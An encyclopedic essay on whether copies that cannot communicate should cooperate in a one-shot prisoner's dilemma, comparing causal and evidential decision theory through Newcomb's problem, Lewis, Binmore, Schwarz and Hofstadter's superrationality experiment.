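# Decision-theoretic cooperation between copies that cannot communicate

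## The prisoner's dilemma played against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Game theorists have studied the dilemma since 1950. Philosophers have long disagreed about a version in which the players are copies of each other and each has good reason to expect the other to choose as it does. Some theories of rational choice imply that the copies should cooperate even though they cannot communicate, while others imply that they should defect even though this leaves both worse off.

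Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for discovering the prisoner's dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. Police hold two robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers both the same bargain. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both keep silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Keeping silent counts as cooperating with the other robber, and confessing counts as defecting.

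The game has four possible payoffs. If both players cooperate, each gets R, the reward, and if both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player then gets more by defecting whatever the other does, since defection yields T instead of R if the other cooperates and P instead of S if the other defects. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. To reach this conclusion, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, not how clever or kind the other is.

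This section concerns the one-shot game, which is played only once. Repetition changes the problem because a player can punish defection in a later round. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair did not defect in every one. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. Copies who play only once have no later rounds in which to punish defection, so any reason they have to cooperate must come from their being copies.

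### What the copies share and what they lack

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the case in a form that makes the stakes plain. An agent and her "perfect psychological twin" face these payoffs, in dollars:

| | The twin cooperates | The twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | 1,000,000 each | agent 0, twin 1,001,000 |
| **The agent defects** | agent 1,001,000, twin 0 | 1,000 each |

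T is 1,001,000, R is 1,000,000, P is 1,000 and S is 0. These dollar amounts stand for utility, meaning how much the agent values each outcome overall. Any guilt the agent would feel about taking the extra thousand, for example, is already included in the figures, so it can't be a further reason to cooperate.

The twins reason in the same way from the same considerations, and both know this. They sit in separate rooms and send no messages, and neither twin's decision causes the other's. Any link between their choices comes from their similarity, which existed before either began to think.

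A decision procedure is the function or program that turns what an agent knows into what it does. A copy is an agent running the same decision procedure as another, and an exact copy also receives the same inputs. If the procedure is deterministic, exact copies must choose alike, so one cannot defect while the other cooperates. That outcome can occur if the copies receive different inputs or the procedure involves chance.

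Copies may also know each other's code, since each need only look at its own. But an agent that knows the program does not yet know what it will output, because the agent is still running it. It cannot look up the copy's answer and then respond, since that answer is the one it is trying to reach.

People rarely face anything like a copy of themselves. In experiments, real twins cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma more than strangers do, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, nothing suggests that they do so by reasoning about their similarity. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that an AI agent, by contrast, may well face a copy or near-copy of itself, because people routinely copy programs. This could happen, for instance, when different people use the same agent to act on their behalf.

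### Causal and evidential decision theory

The dominance argument relies on a pattern of reasoning that fails in some everyday cases, even though the argument looks unanswerable here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he passes or fails, so he had better not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. Dominance reasoning is safe only if the choice of row has no bearing on which column obtains. The two main theories of rational choice agree about the student but disagree about what should count as a bearing.

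Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The agent cannot affect her twin's choice, so she assigns the same probability q to the twin's cooperating whichever act she is considering. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 1,000,000q dollars, and defecting has an expected payoff of 1,000,000q + 1,000 dollars. Defecting is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so a CDT agent defects. Her twin reasons identically and also defects, and each leaves with $1,000.

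Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, considering both what the act causes and what it reveals about the world. Her own cooperation is evidence that her twin cooperates, even though it does not cause the twin to do so. Similarly, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss does not affect the second. If the agent is 90 percent sure that the twin will match her, whichever act she picks, then cooperating has an expected payoff of 900,000 dollars and defecting has one of 101,000. If she is certain of a match, the payoffs are 1,000,000 and 1,000 dollars. An EDT agent cooperates in both cases.

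Both the CDT agent and the EDT agent can accept that the twin will almost certainly do as they do, but only the EDT agent takes that correlation into account when comparing her acts. Two later theories also support cooperation with an exact copy. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of a procedure that it shares with its copy, and under updateless decision theory, it chooses one policy for every copy.

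### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers first noticed the split between the two theories through a different puzzle, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

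In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is very good evidence that the million is there. A CDT agent takes both boxes, because the contents of the opaque box are already settled and taking both yields a thousand dollars more than taking only that box.

The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma is "two Newcomb Problems side by side", one for each prisoner. He restated the dilemma using the sums of money from Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it. He also receives a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand, and nothing he does now affects whether that happens. Newcomb's problem differs only in that he receives the million if and only if someone predicts that he will leave his thousand.

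Lewis then narrowed the difference between the two conditions. He argued that the prediction need not come before the choice, so long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, so long as some process takes place whose result could have supported one. The best such process is a simulation, in which someone builds a replica of the agent, places it in a replica of her situation and watches what it does. The most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner.

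Lewis calculated that the replica does not have to be a good one. Let c be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent does, and d the probability that the other player defects given that the agent does. By the evidential calculation, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1,000,000c and defecting has one of 1,000,000(1 − d) + 1,000, so cooperating is better when the average of c and d exceeds 0.5005. Because the other player's cooperation is worth 1,000,000 and defecting adds only 1,000, the two theories conflict even when a player's choice predicts the other's only slightly better than a coin toss.

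Lewis favored defecting, however alike the prisoners might be, and renamed it "ratting" because he considered it rational. He argued that nobody can consistently take one box and defect, or take both boxes and cooperate, since "these two opinions are one opinion in two guises."

If he was right, opinion on Newcomb's problem is a fair guide to opinion on the twins. Philosophers remain divided on that problem. In the 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, about 31 percent of respondents accepted or leaned towards one box (*Survey Results*) and 39 percent towards two (*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*). Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 21 percent favoured one box and 73 percent favoured two.

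*Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici 2023) defends Lewis against two objections to the equivalence that bear directly on copies. One, from Howard Sobel, is that a player can be nearly certain of a match even if her own choice is no evidence of the other player's. Suppose she is 99 percent sure that she will cooperate and, on separate grounds, 99 percent sure that the other player will. The chance that they match is about 98 percent. But if she were to defect, she would still expect the other to cooperate, so c is 0.99, d is 0.01, and their average is 0.5, just under Lewis's threshold. An EDT agent in that position defects. Badici answers that Lewis meant similar reasoning, not just similar results. That seems right, but the example still shows that the evidential case for cooperation depends on how much one agent's act reveals about the other's, which is different from how often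 they act alike.

José Luis Bermúdez objected that players who are practically certain to match cannot take two of the four outcomes seriously, and that a prisoner's dilemma requires all four. Badici replies that Lewis never required near-certainty and that even a poor replica is enough. This defends Lewis's general thesis but doesn't help with exact copies, who are certain to match. A better reply in their case is that the inequality T > R > P > S ranks the outcomes without assigning them probabilities, so an agent can prefer exploiting her copy to cooperating with it while knowing that she will never get the chance. It is harder to say whether that unreachable outcome should affect her decision, and much of the disagreement between CDT's defenders and critics is over this question.

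### Whose payoff each copy wants

The dilemma arises only if each copy wants its own payoff. Copies can want different things when their shared goal contains a word like "my". For example, if a program's goal is to increase the balance of its own account, a copy with a separate account has identical code but tries to increase a different balance.

Suppose instead that both copies want the total to be as large as possible, no matter who receives it. If the other copy cooperates, cooperating yields a total of 2,000,000 dollars and defecting yields 1,001,000. If the other copy defects, cooperating yields 1,001,000 and defecting yields 2,000. Cooperation is now best whatever the other copy does, so CDT and EDT both recommend it, and the copies need no theory about the link between their choices. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because each copy's own dollar payoff no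 longer measures what it values.

With these payoffs, a slight concern for the copy is enough to make cooperation the dominant choice. Cooperating costs an agent 1,000 dollars and gives the copy 1,000,000 more, whether the copy cooperates or defects. If the agent values each dollar the copy receives at a fraction w of a dollar of its own, cooperation dominates when w is greater than one thousandth. Readers who find it obvious that one should cooperate with one's twin may therefore be assuming a little concern for the twin without noticing.

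The dilemma can also arise between unselfish players. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds with 10,000 dollars each to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units, and the towns are different. If both give to the climate, each fund counts 40,000 units. If both clean streets, each counts 30,000. If one cleans streets while the other gives to the climate, the first counts 50,000 and the second 20,000. These payoffs again satisfy T > R > P > S, although neither fund is selfish and the two agree on most of what matters. The conflict depends on whether their goals rank the outcomes differently once details such as the town are specified.

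### Two ways of being less than an exact copy

Exact copies with separate payoffs are the simplest case, but few real pairs of agents will fit it. Their code may differ because one program received an update that the other missed, or because the same learning algorithm produced them from similar but not identical data. Lewis's threshold of 0.5005 makes it seem that the evidential argument needs only a weak correlation between the agents' choices, but that figure depends on the payoffs. In Badici's version, the larger prize is 1,100 dollars and the smaller one is still 1,000, which raises the threshold to 0.9545. A difference in code too small to matter when the larger prize is a million dollars could therefore defeat the argument when the gain from cooperating is modest. Arguments that rest on the two agents computing the same function, rather than on how well one predicts the other, may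 be even more sensitive to such differences, since it is unclear whether two slightly different programs compute the same function at all.

Agents can also fall short of being exact copies because their experiences differ. Two programs may start from the same file, and then one reads a message that the other never sees, or learns that it is in the second room rather than the first. Their code is still identical, but the same procedure can return different answers to different inputs. An agent that has learned something its copy does not know can no longer assume that the copy is working through the same problem. This raises the question of how differing experiences affect the case for cooperation.

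## The case for defecting even against an exact copy

Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should defect even against an exact copy that she is certain will act as she does. Most of the dispute is about whether their argument leaves out something that a rational agent should consider.

### The dominance argument

In the twins' dilemma, the argument for defecting runs as follows.

1. The copy will either cooperate or defect, and nothing the agent does can affect which.
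2. If the copy cooperates, the agent gets $1,001,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating.
3. If the copy defects, the agent gets $1,000 by defecting and nothing by cooperating.
4. So whatever the copy does, the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting than she would by cooperating.
5. An agent should not choose an act if another would leave her better off however things stand outside her influence. She should therefore defect.

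The agent can be certain that her copy will act as she does and still consistently accept each of these steps. The copy's act is caused by its own program running in its own room. Those causes may match the causes of her act in every detail, but she still does not control them.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) rejects CDT but states its rule clearly. The value of an act a is the sum, over every state s the world might be in, of P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s), where u(a, s) is how much the agent values the result of doing a in state s. The expression do(a) means that she imagines setting her act to a while holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Her copy's act is also held fixed, so its probability is the same under do(cooperate) as under do(defect), even if she is certain that the two acts will match.

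CDT's advice sometimes depends on what the agent expects to do. Levinstein and Soares's "Cheating Death in Damascus" takes its title from a puzzle in which Death has perfectly predicted which of two cities an agent will be in tomorrow, and will meet her there. If she is confident that she will stay in Damascus, CDT favours fleeing to Aleppo, and if she is confident that she will flee, it favours staying. In the twins' dilemma, CDT favours defecting whatever the agent expects to do. Defecting looks $1,000 better to her whether she is certain that she and her copy will both defect or certain that they will both cooperate.

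Lewis granted that cooperators are justified in thinking that people who cooperate will probably meet with cooperation from like-minded partners. He objected that this belief is no reason to cooperate, because a prisoner's partner will betray him or not regardless of what he does. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), a later paper on Newcomb's problem, Lewis traced the disagreement to two kinds of conditional. In the twins' case, "if I cooperate, my copy will cooperate" is true, and it describes what the agent should expect on learning that she cooperates. "If I were to cooperate, I would be a thousand dollars poorer than I will be" is also true, on a causal theorist's reading, and Lewis thought that choices should rest on conditionals of this second kind. He set aside "back-tracking" readings, on which one reasons from a different act to different earlier causes, and from those to a different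 act by the copy.

If exact copies run a deterministic program, then on this reading steps 2 and 3 each compare two payoffs, one of which belongs to an outcome that identical programs with identical inputs cannot produce. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint, that under CDT we imagine the agent's act changing while her decision function stays the same. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee report he later published on his blog, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that a causal theorist imagines the function giving a different output as well. That seems a good answer for a single agent, but for exact copies it means imagining that the same function returns different answers in the two rooms.

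A causal theorist can accept that exact copies with the same inputs cannot choose differently. Any deterministic agent who compares two acts has to imagine at least one that her program and inputs rule out, so impossibility alone cannot disqualify an option. Causal theorists and their critics disagree about what else to change when imagining a different act. Causal theorists change only the act's effects, whereas their critics also change what the copy does.

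### Binmore's objection to arguing from symmetry

Some opponents of cooperation attack the reasoning that leads people to cooperate. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, quote a version of that reasoning from J. V. Howard. One player notices that the other is very like him and in the same situation. He concludes that the other will reach whatever decision he reaches, just as two good students given the same sum will get the same answer. Since mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, he cooperates.

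The game theorist Ken Binmore regards arguments for cooperating with an exact copy as "magical reasoning", in which people twist logic to reach the conclusion they want. *Why all the fuss?* (Binmore, 2015) compares them to a question his mother used to ask when he misbehaved, which was what if everybody behaved like that. He would silently answer that he was not everybody, just himself.

The objection to the argument from symmetry is that it treats the player's choice in two incompatible ways. The conclusion that the players will match depends on both doing what reason requires, which leaves only one answer open to them. But the argument then treats both answers as open, with the other player following whichever one this player picks. If this player really is free to depart from the rational answer, nothing guarantees that the other will too, just as one student's wrong total does not change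 what another student writes for the same sum.

On this view, rational players do make the same choice, but only because each of them defects. Binmore (2007), in *Game Theory*, imagines an authoritative book that tells rational players how to play every game. He uses the game of Chicken to show that the book cannot recommend a pair of moves if one player would gain by departing from them. The same reasoning applies here. If the book recommended cooperation, each reader would expect the other to cooperate and would do better by defecting, so neither would follow the advice. The book could recommend defection, because a reader who expects the other to defect does best by defecting too.

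Binmore also derives defection from the meaning of the payoffs, which he takes to record what a player would choose if she knew the other player's move. T > R means that she would defect if she knew he had cooperated, and P > S means that she would defect if she knew he had defected. Since she would defect in either case, she doesn't need to know his move. Someone who would not exploit a cooperating partner is playing a different game. Binmore doesn't think it is a problem if this makes his conclusion a tautology, since nobody rejects 2 + 2 = 4 for being one.

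Both arguments are less decisive against a literal copy than against a fellow rational player. Copies match because they run the same program on the same inputs, so they would match even if the program were badly flawed. Two copies of a student with the same mistaken idea of addition would write down the same wrong total. Lewis noted in a footnote that partners can be alike because they share "the same sorts of irrationality". The argument from payoffs also has a gap, because it covers an agent who has learned what her copy did, while the agent in the dilemma has to choose without knowing. Binmore still needs the disputed premise that the agent's choice has no bearing on which case she is in before he can move from "I would defect in either case" to "I should defect now".

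In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the economist Giacomo Bonanno calls a choice rational if it is the best one given the player's preferences and beliefs. If a player believes that the other will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects, then cooperating is rational, so a critic has to find fault with her beliefs. The usual principles for revising beliefs under a supposition require only coherence, and her beliefs are coherent. Critics therefore add the requirement that she regard the same moves by the other player as possible whichever move she supposes herself to make. They argue that the players choose independently, so neither choice can influence the other.

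For literal copies, then, "fallacy" seems too strong. The player who cooperates has rejected a premise about which beliefs should guide a choice. She has not contradicted herself by rejecting it, and defenders of CDT have to argue for the premise.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One objection to calling defection rational is that two copies who defect end up much poorer than two who cooperate. Lewis called this the "why ain'cha rich?" taunt and answered it for Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box usually become millionaires. He said "the riches were reserved for the irrational," so people who take both boxes never had a chance at the million.

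The same answer works for the twins. An agent chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 if her copy cooperates, and between nothing and $1,000 if her copy defects. The defector took the larger of the two sums available to her, and the cooperator took the smaller. Their final wealth therefore doesn't show who chose better, because each of the cooperator's options was worth $1,000,000 more than the defector's equivalent option.

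This answer is less comfortable in the twins' case than in Newcomb's problem, because no predictor has set out to reward irrational people. Each cooperator's million comes from the other cooperator, who gave up $1,000 to provide it. A causal theorist can still say that neither cooperator caused her own good fortune. But each defector is poor because the other defected, so the two of them cannot blame an outsider for rigging the payoffs.

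Lewis hoped to show that both sides should regard the taunt as harmless, since a good enough predictor could make any kind of rationality unprofitable. He tried to imagine a predictor who rewards whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standards, but found that no such predictor could exist. Once an agent expects a large reward for a choice, making that choice is excellent news, which makes it rational by EDT's standards. An evidential theorist can therefore deny that rational people ever knowingly end up poor in this way, and Lewis concluded that the two sides were at a standoff.

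Later defenders of CDT have disagreed about whether the taunt needs a further answer. *Richness and rationality* (2018) argues that it cannot settle whether CDT is an adequate theory. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a causal theorist answer that the mark of rationality is the wealth an agent creates over the long run, which may differ from the wealth she ends up with. This fits Newcomb's problem well, since taking the second box adds $1,000 to what the agent would otherwise have had. Between twins, the result depends on whose wealth counts. A defector creates $1,000 more for herself than a cooperator does, but a cooperator creates $1,000,000 for her copy. The twins care only about their own payoffs, so by their standard the defector still does better.

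### A good disposition and a rational act

Schwarz accepts more of the critics' case than Lewis did but still recommends defection. He was reviewing a defence of functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if setting the output of her decision function wherever that function is computed. In his version of the dilemma, Twinky and her clone can each confess (defect) or stay silent. Schwarz agrees that people who stay silent fare better than those who confess, but he says that Twinky herself should confess.

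These answers are compatible because one is about which disposition it is good to have, and the other is about which act is rational for someone already in the situation. Schwarz describes the first as an engineer's problem of choosing which decision rule to give an agent so that it does best over its lifetime. The best rule might sometimes require an act that leaves the agent worse off than it needed to be.

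The difference is clearer in a case of blackmail. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once, and nobody will ever be in a position to blackmail her again. According to FDT, she should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because she is already being blackmailed. As he puts it, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Twinky is in a similar position. It may be good to have a clone who stays silent, but she can't choose to have one.

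He also doesn't think an engineer should always build an FDT agent. If somebody punished agents for using FDT, a designer would be wise to build something else. Even without such punishment, he would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others, since Twinky would stay silent anyway if she cared enough about her clone.

A reader objected in the comments that Schwarz's comparisons relied on impossible situations, since a perfect predictor never leaves a million for someone who will take both boxes. Schwarz replied in January 2019 that his cases all allowed for some error. He granted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but denied that this is the right test. He preferred to compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. He wrote that selfish CDT agents generally do better by that measure,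 but admitted that he could not prove it was the right one.

His preferred test holds the copy's act fixed, and by that test the twin who defects gains $1,000 every time. But anyone who thinks the copy's act should vary with the agent's own act will reject the test for the same reason they reject step 5 of the dominance argument. His reply to the reader also does not extend to exact copies of a deterministic program, because their acts always match, without error. No such agent has ever defected against a cooperating copy and collected the extra $1,000, so the argument for defecting in that case rests entirely on what would have happened.

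### Doubt about being the original

Some philosophers have looked for a way to get the larger payoff without giving up CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might simulate the agent, in which case the agent cannot be sure she isn't the simulation. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the opaque box, and if she is real, it costs her $1,000. By purely causal reasoning, taking one box is then worth $499,500 more on average than taking both.

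Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this idea extends. They start with the policy, which may be a probability of cooperating, that looks best in advance by evidential standards. These standards take into account how other agents' behaviour varies with the policy. They then look for beliefs about who and where the agent is under which CDT allows that policy, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it everywhere else cannot gain by departing from it now.

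The argument for exact copies builds on an earlier theorem by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. It uses a rule called generalised thirding, under which an agent who is unsure where she is gives each possible location a probability proportional to the number of instances of herself she expects there. If everything that depends on her policy acts exactly as she does, causal decision theory combined with this rule always allows the policy that was best in advance.

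In the twins case, the agent gives probability one half to being the original and one half to being the copy. Cooperating costs the original $1,000 if she is the original and gives the original $1,000,000 if she is the copy. The average gain is again $499,500, however likely the other instance is to cooperate, so CDT allows only full cooperation.

However, this calculation assumes that the agent wants the original's payoff even if she is the copy. In the standard dilemma, each twin wants her own payoff. An agent who is unsure which twin she is therefore gains $1,000 by defecting, whichever one she is, so she defects despite her uncertainty.

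The method does recommend cooperating if the agent thinks she might be a simulation of the original inside the copy's reasoning, because such a simulation could plausibly want what the original wants. Cooper and colleagues apply this idea to a variant of the dilemma between two sisters, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that makes her forget, faces the choice twice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. In one version, Dorothea can treat Theodora as running three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening, then doing what most of them do five times in six and the opposite otherwise. With two awakenings, there are six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

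CDT then allows her three policies: always defecting, cooperating about 36 percent of the time, and cooperating about 88 percent of the time. Judged in advance, the 88 percent policy is the best and the 36 percent policy is the worst. In this case the altered beliefs make the best policy permissible but give a CDT agent no reason to choose it over the other two.

The general results also require that the other party's behaviour change smoothly, or at least without jumps, as the agent's policy changes, and that separate instances randomise independently. An exact copy meets the first condition because it follows the same policy. Two copies that share a random seed would violate the second condition, but this does not matter if they cooperate with certainty.

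A more basic problem for the twins is that an exact copy doesn't need to simulate anyone. It runs the shared program to choose its own action for its own payoff. A causal theorist who wants to cooperate on these grounds must therefore either believe in simulations that the story doesn't include or care about the original's money even though they might be the copy. Otherwise, under CDT, both twins should still defect.

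## Cooperating because the copy's choice is evidence

EDT recommends cooperating because an agent who cannot affect her copy's choice can still treat her own choice as evidence about it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published the best-known version of this idea in *Scientific American* in June 1983 and reprinted it in *Metamagical Themas* (1985).

### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

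Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and offered them real money in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each had to reply with a single letter, C to cooperate or D to defect, which would count as their move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would therefore win $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. A lone defector would win $95. Hofstadter asked his friends to win as much as they could for themselves, without worrying about beating the others, and not to consult anyone.

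He hoped the players would reason from symmetry and treat the problem like an arithmetic problem with one right answer, such as 507 divided by 13. If reason alone settles the matter, they will either all cooperate or all defect. Everyone wins more if they all cooperate than if they all defect, so a player who understands this cooperates, and the others do too because they have followed the same steps.

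Hofstadter called players who reason this way superrational. They must reason well, expect one another to reason well, expect one another to expect this, and so on.

He thought the argument still worked if the other players' answers were already in sealed envelopes on the player's desk. Suppose the envelopes contain answers to the division problem, and she notices a mistake and changes her own answer from 49 to 39. She will now expect to find 39 in the other envelopes, though she knows her correction didn't change their contents. Similarly, a player who is persuaded to cooperate should then expect the envelopes to contain Cs.

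Hofstadter also checked whether randomising would be better. If both players in a pair cooperate with the same probability x, each expects to win 1 + 3x − x² dollars. This keeps rising from x = 0 to x = 1, so they do best by cooperating for certain.

*Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Fourny, 2017) defines the idea formally. In a symmetric game, the players have the same options and would swap payoffs if they swapped choices. Superrational players consider only the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing, and pick the best of these. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's choice is the best one given what the others are doing. In Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. Superrational drivers both swerve, whereas in the game's two Nash equilibria only one does.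 *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends superrationality to asymmetric games, though some of these have no such solution.

Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors won $43 each and the cooperators $15. Many of the defectors used the dominance argument, including Sidney Nagel, who lost sleep over his decision but concluded that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does." Several of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to superrationality. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to report that he had defected. The experiment suggests that twenty clever people given the same letter may not think very much alike, but it can't show who was right.

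### From one right answer to good news

As the decision theorist Abram Demski points out, Hofstadter relied on examples and never published a full theory of superrationality. His argument also doesn't establish that, if reason allows only one answer, the answer is to cooperate. Binmore agrees that rational players will choose alike but thinks they will all defect.

Under EDT, Hofstadter's conclusion follows from weaker assumptions. The agent only has to be unsure what she will do and to think the other player is sufficiently more likely to cooperate if she cooperates than if she doesn't. She doesn't have to believe that the dilemma has a single rational answer, or that anyone playing it is rational.

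In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld distinguishes two versions of Hofstadter's letter. In one, the players read that they are all rational, and in the other, they read that they think alike about strange problems of this kind. He considers the second version, which is also the one that fits copies, a firmer basis for cooperation.

This argument relies on a correlation in the agent's beliefs. If two similar programs both cooperated in all of a thousand trials, a statistician would find no correlation between their choices, because neither choice ever varied. But someone who was new to the programs and saw one cooperate would have good reason to expect the same from the other. Oesterheld points out that evidential reasoning needs only this correlation in beliefs.

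### How strong the evidence has to be

Let p be the probability that the other player acts as the agent does, and suppose that it is the same whichever act she chooses. Using the payoffs T, R, P and S, her expected payoffs are

- pR + (1 − p)S if she cooperates, and
- pP + (1 − p)T if she defects.

Cooperating is better when p(R − P) is greater than (1 − p)(T − S). Solving for p gives the condition

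p > (T − S) / ((R − P) + (T − S)).

R − P is what each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting. T − S is the difference in payoff between exploiting the other player and being exploited. In a prisoner's dilemma T − S is larger than R − P, so the threshold is above one half, and it is always below 1. Whatever the exact payoffs, an EDT agent therefore defects against a player whose choice she regards as an independent coin toss and cooperates with one who is certain to match her.

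| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | T − S | R − P | Cooperate if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins: 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000, 0 | 1,001,000 | 999,000 | 0.5005 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Hofstadter's letter: 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5 | 2 | about 0.71 |

A match may be more likely after one act than after the other. If c and d are again the chances of a match after cooperating and after defecting, she should cooperate when c(R − S) + d(T − P) is greater than T − S. With Hofstadter's payoffs this becomes 3c + 4d > 5, so d has more weight than c. If c is 0.62 and d is 0.82, cooperating is better. If the two figures are swapped, defecting is better, even though their average is the same.

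By this standard, the friends who received Hofstadter's letter were not nearly similar enough. Two of them picked at random would have made the same choice about 56 percent of the time, not the required 71 percent. Even 56 percent overstates the support for the evidential argument, since two people can often agree without either one's choice being evidence of the other's, as in Sobel's example.

Much weaker evidence can be enough when one act of cooperation helps many people. In Oesterheld's version of the letter game, each of twenty players can either give $2 to every other player or take $5 for herself. Cooperating is better news for her than defecting if it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5, since each of them gives her $2. This requires raising the probability that each of the other nineteen cooperates by about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter's game lacks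 this advantage because a defector gains separately from each pairing, so the gain from defecting also grows with the number of players.

### When the agent already knows her own mind

Critics of evidential cooperation argue that an agent's own choice can stop being useful evidence of its copy's choice once the agent knows something else. Similarly, wet grass is normally a sign of rain, but not to someone who knows that a sprinkler has been running. Philosophers say that the sprinkler screens off the rain from the wet grass.

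A player's choice can stop being useful evidence if she learns what the other players will do. Oesterheld imagines a player who is about to post her C when a postal worker, who can predict the replies almost perfectly, tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. Her own choice now tells her hardly anything more about theirs, so by EDT's standards she should defect. The same is true if the postal worker predicts that everyone else will cooperate. If all the players hear predictions like this, they all defect and end up poorer than if they had heard nothing. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power." He thinks players can avoid this outcome by committing to a policy before they hear the prediction, an idea built into updateless decision theory.

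An agent's choice can also stop being evidence of her copy's choice when she learns about herself. Suppose two players share an inclination, which is equally likely to be cooperative or uncooperative. Players cooperate 90 percent of the time if the inclination is cooperative and 10 percent of the time if it is uncooperative, and given the inclination, they choose independently. An agent who doesn't know which inclination she has should expect the other player to choose as she does with probability 0.82. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.64 and defecting 1.36, so she should cooperate.

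If she then looks inward and finds the cooperative inclination, she knows that the other player has it too and will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever she does. Her expected payoff is now 1.8 if she cooperates and 2.8 if she defects, so she should defect by the standards of both EDT and CDT. Defecting becomes the better choice once she is more than about 83 percent sure that her inclination is cooperative.

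Evidential theorists first used this line of thought to defend their own theory. They called it the "tickle" defence, after the idea that an agent can notice a tickle, or urge, before acting on it. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger describes the defence as the claim that sophisticated agents can break the link between their acts and the state of the world by examining their own beliefs and desires. EDT would then give the same advice as CDT. Earlier models of deliberation seemed to show that the defence fails in Newcomb's problem, but Huttegger argues that it works when one models rational deliberation properly. If he is right, and the result carries over to the twins, an evidential theorist who thinks carefully enough about herself will defect.

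One of Hofstadter's friends, Scott Buresh, reasoned this way. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted that six or seven people would cooperate (six did). He then treated his prediction as fixed, calculated that he would win about three times as much by defecting, and defected. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had treated his feelings as typical but not his calculation, even though other people like him would do the same calculation and reach the same result.

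An agent's doubts can also be evidence. Hofstadter describes a game, invented by Bob Wolf, in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worthwhile only if each of the others is at least 89 percent likely to hold back too. A player who notices herself wavering has some reason to think that the others are wavering, and therefore more reason to push. She should expect the others to realise this too. Evidential reasoning can therefore prevent cooperation even in a game where everyone would hold back if they were sure of the others.

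### Replies on behalf of cooperation

Screening off is much less of a problem for exact copies running a deterministic program. The players in the example above shared an inclination but departed from it independently, whereas exact copies depart from it together or not at all. The copy has noticed whatever the agent has noticed about herself, and the rest of their reasoning will also be the same. As long as the agent still considers both acts possible, she should expect her copy to match her with probability 1, even if she is 99.9 percent sure that she will defect.

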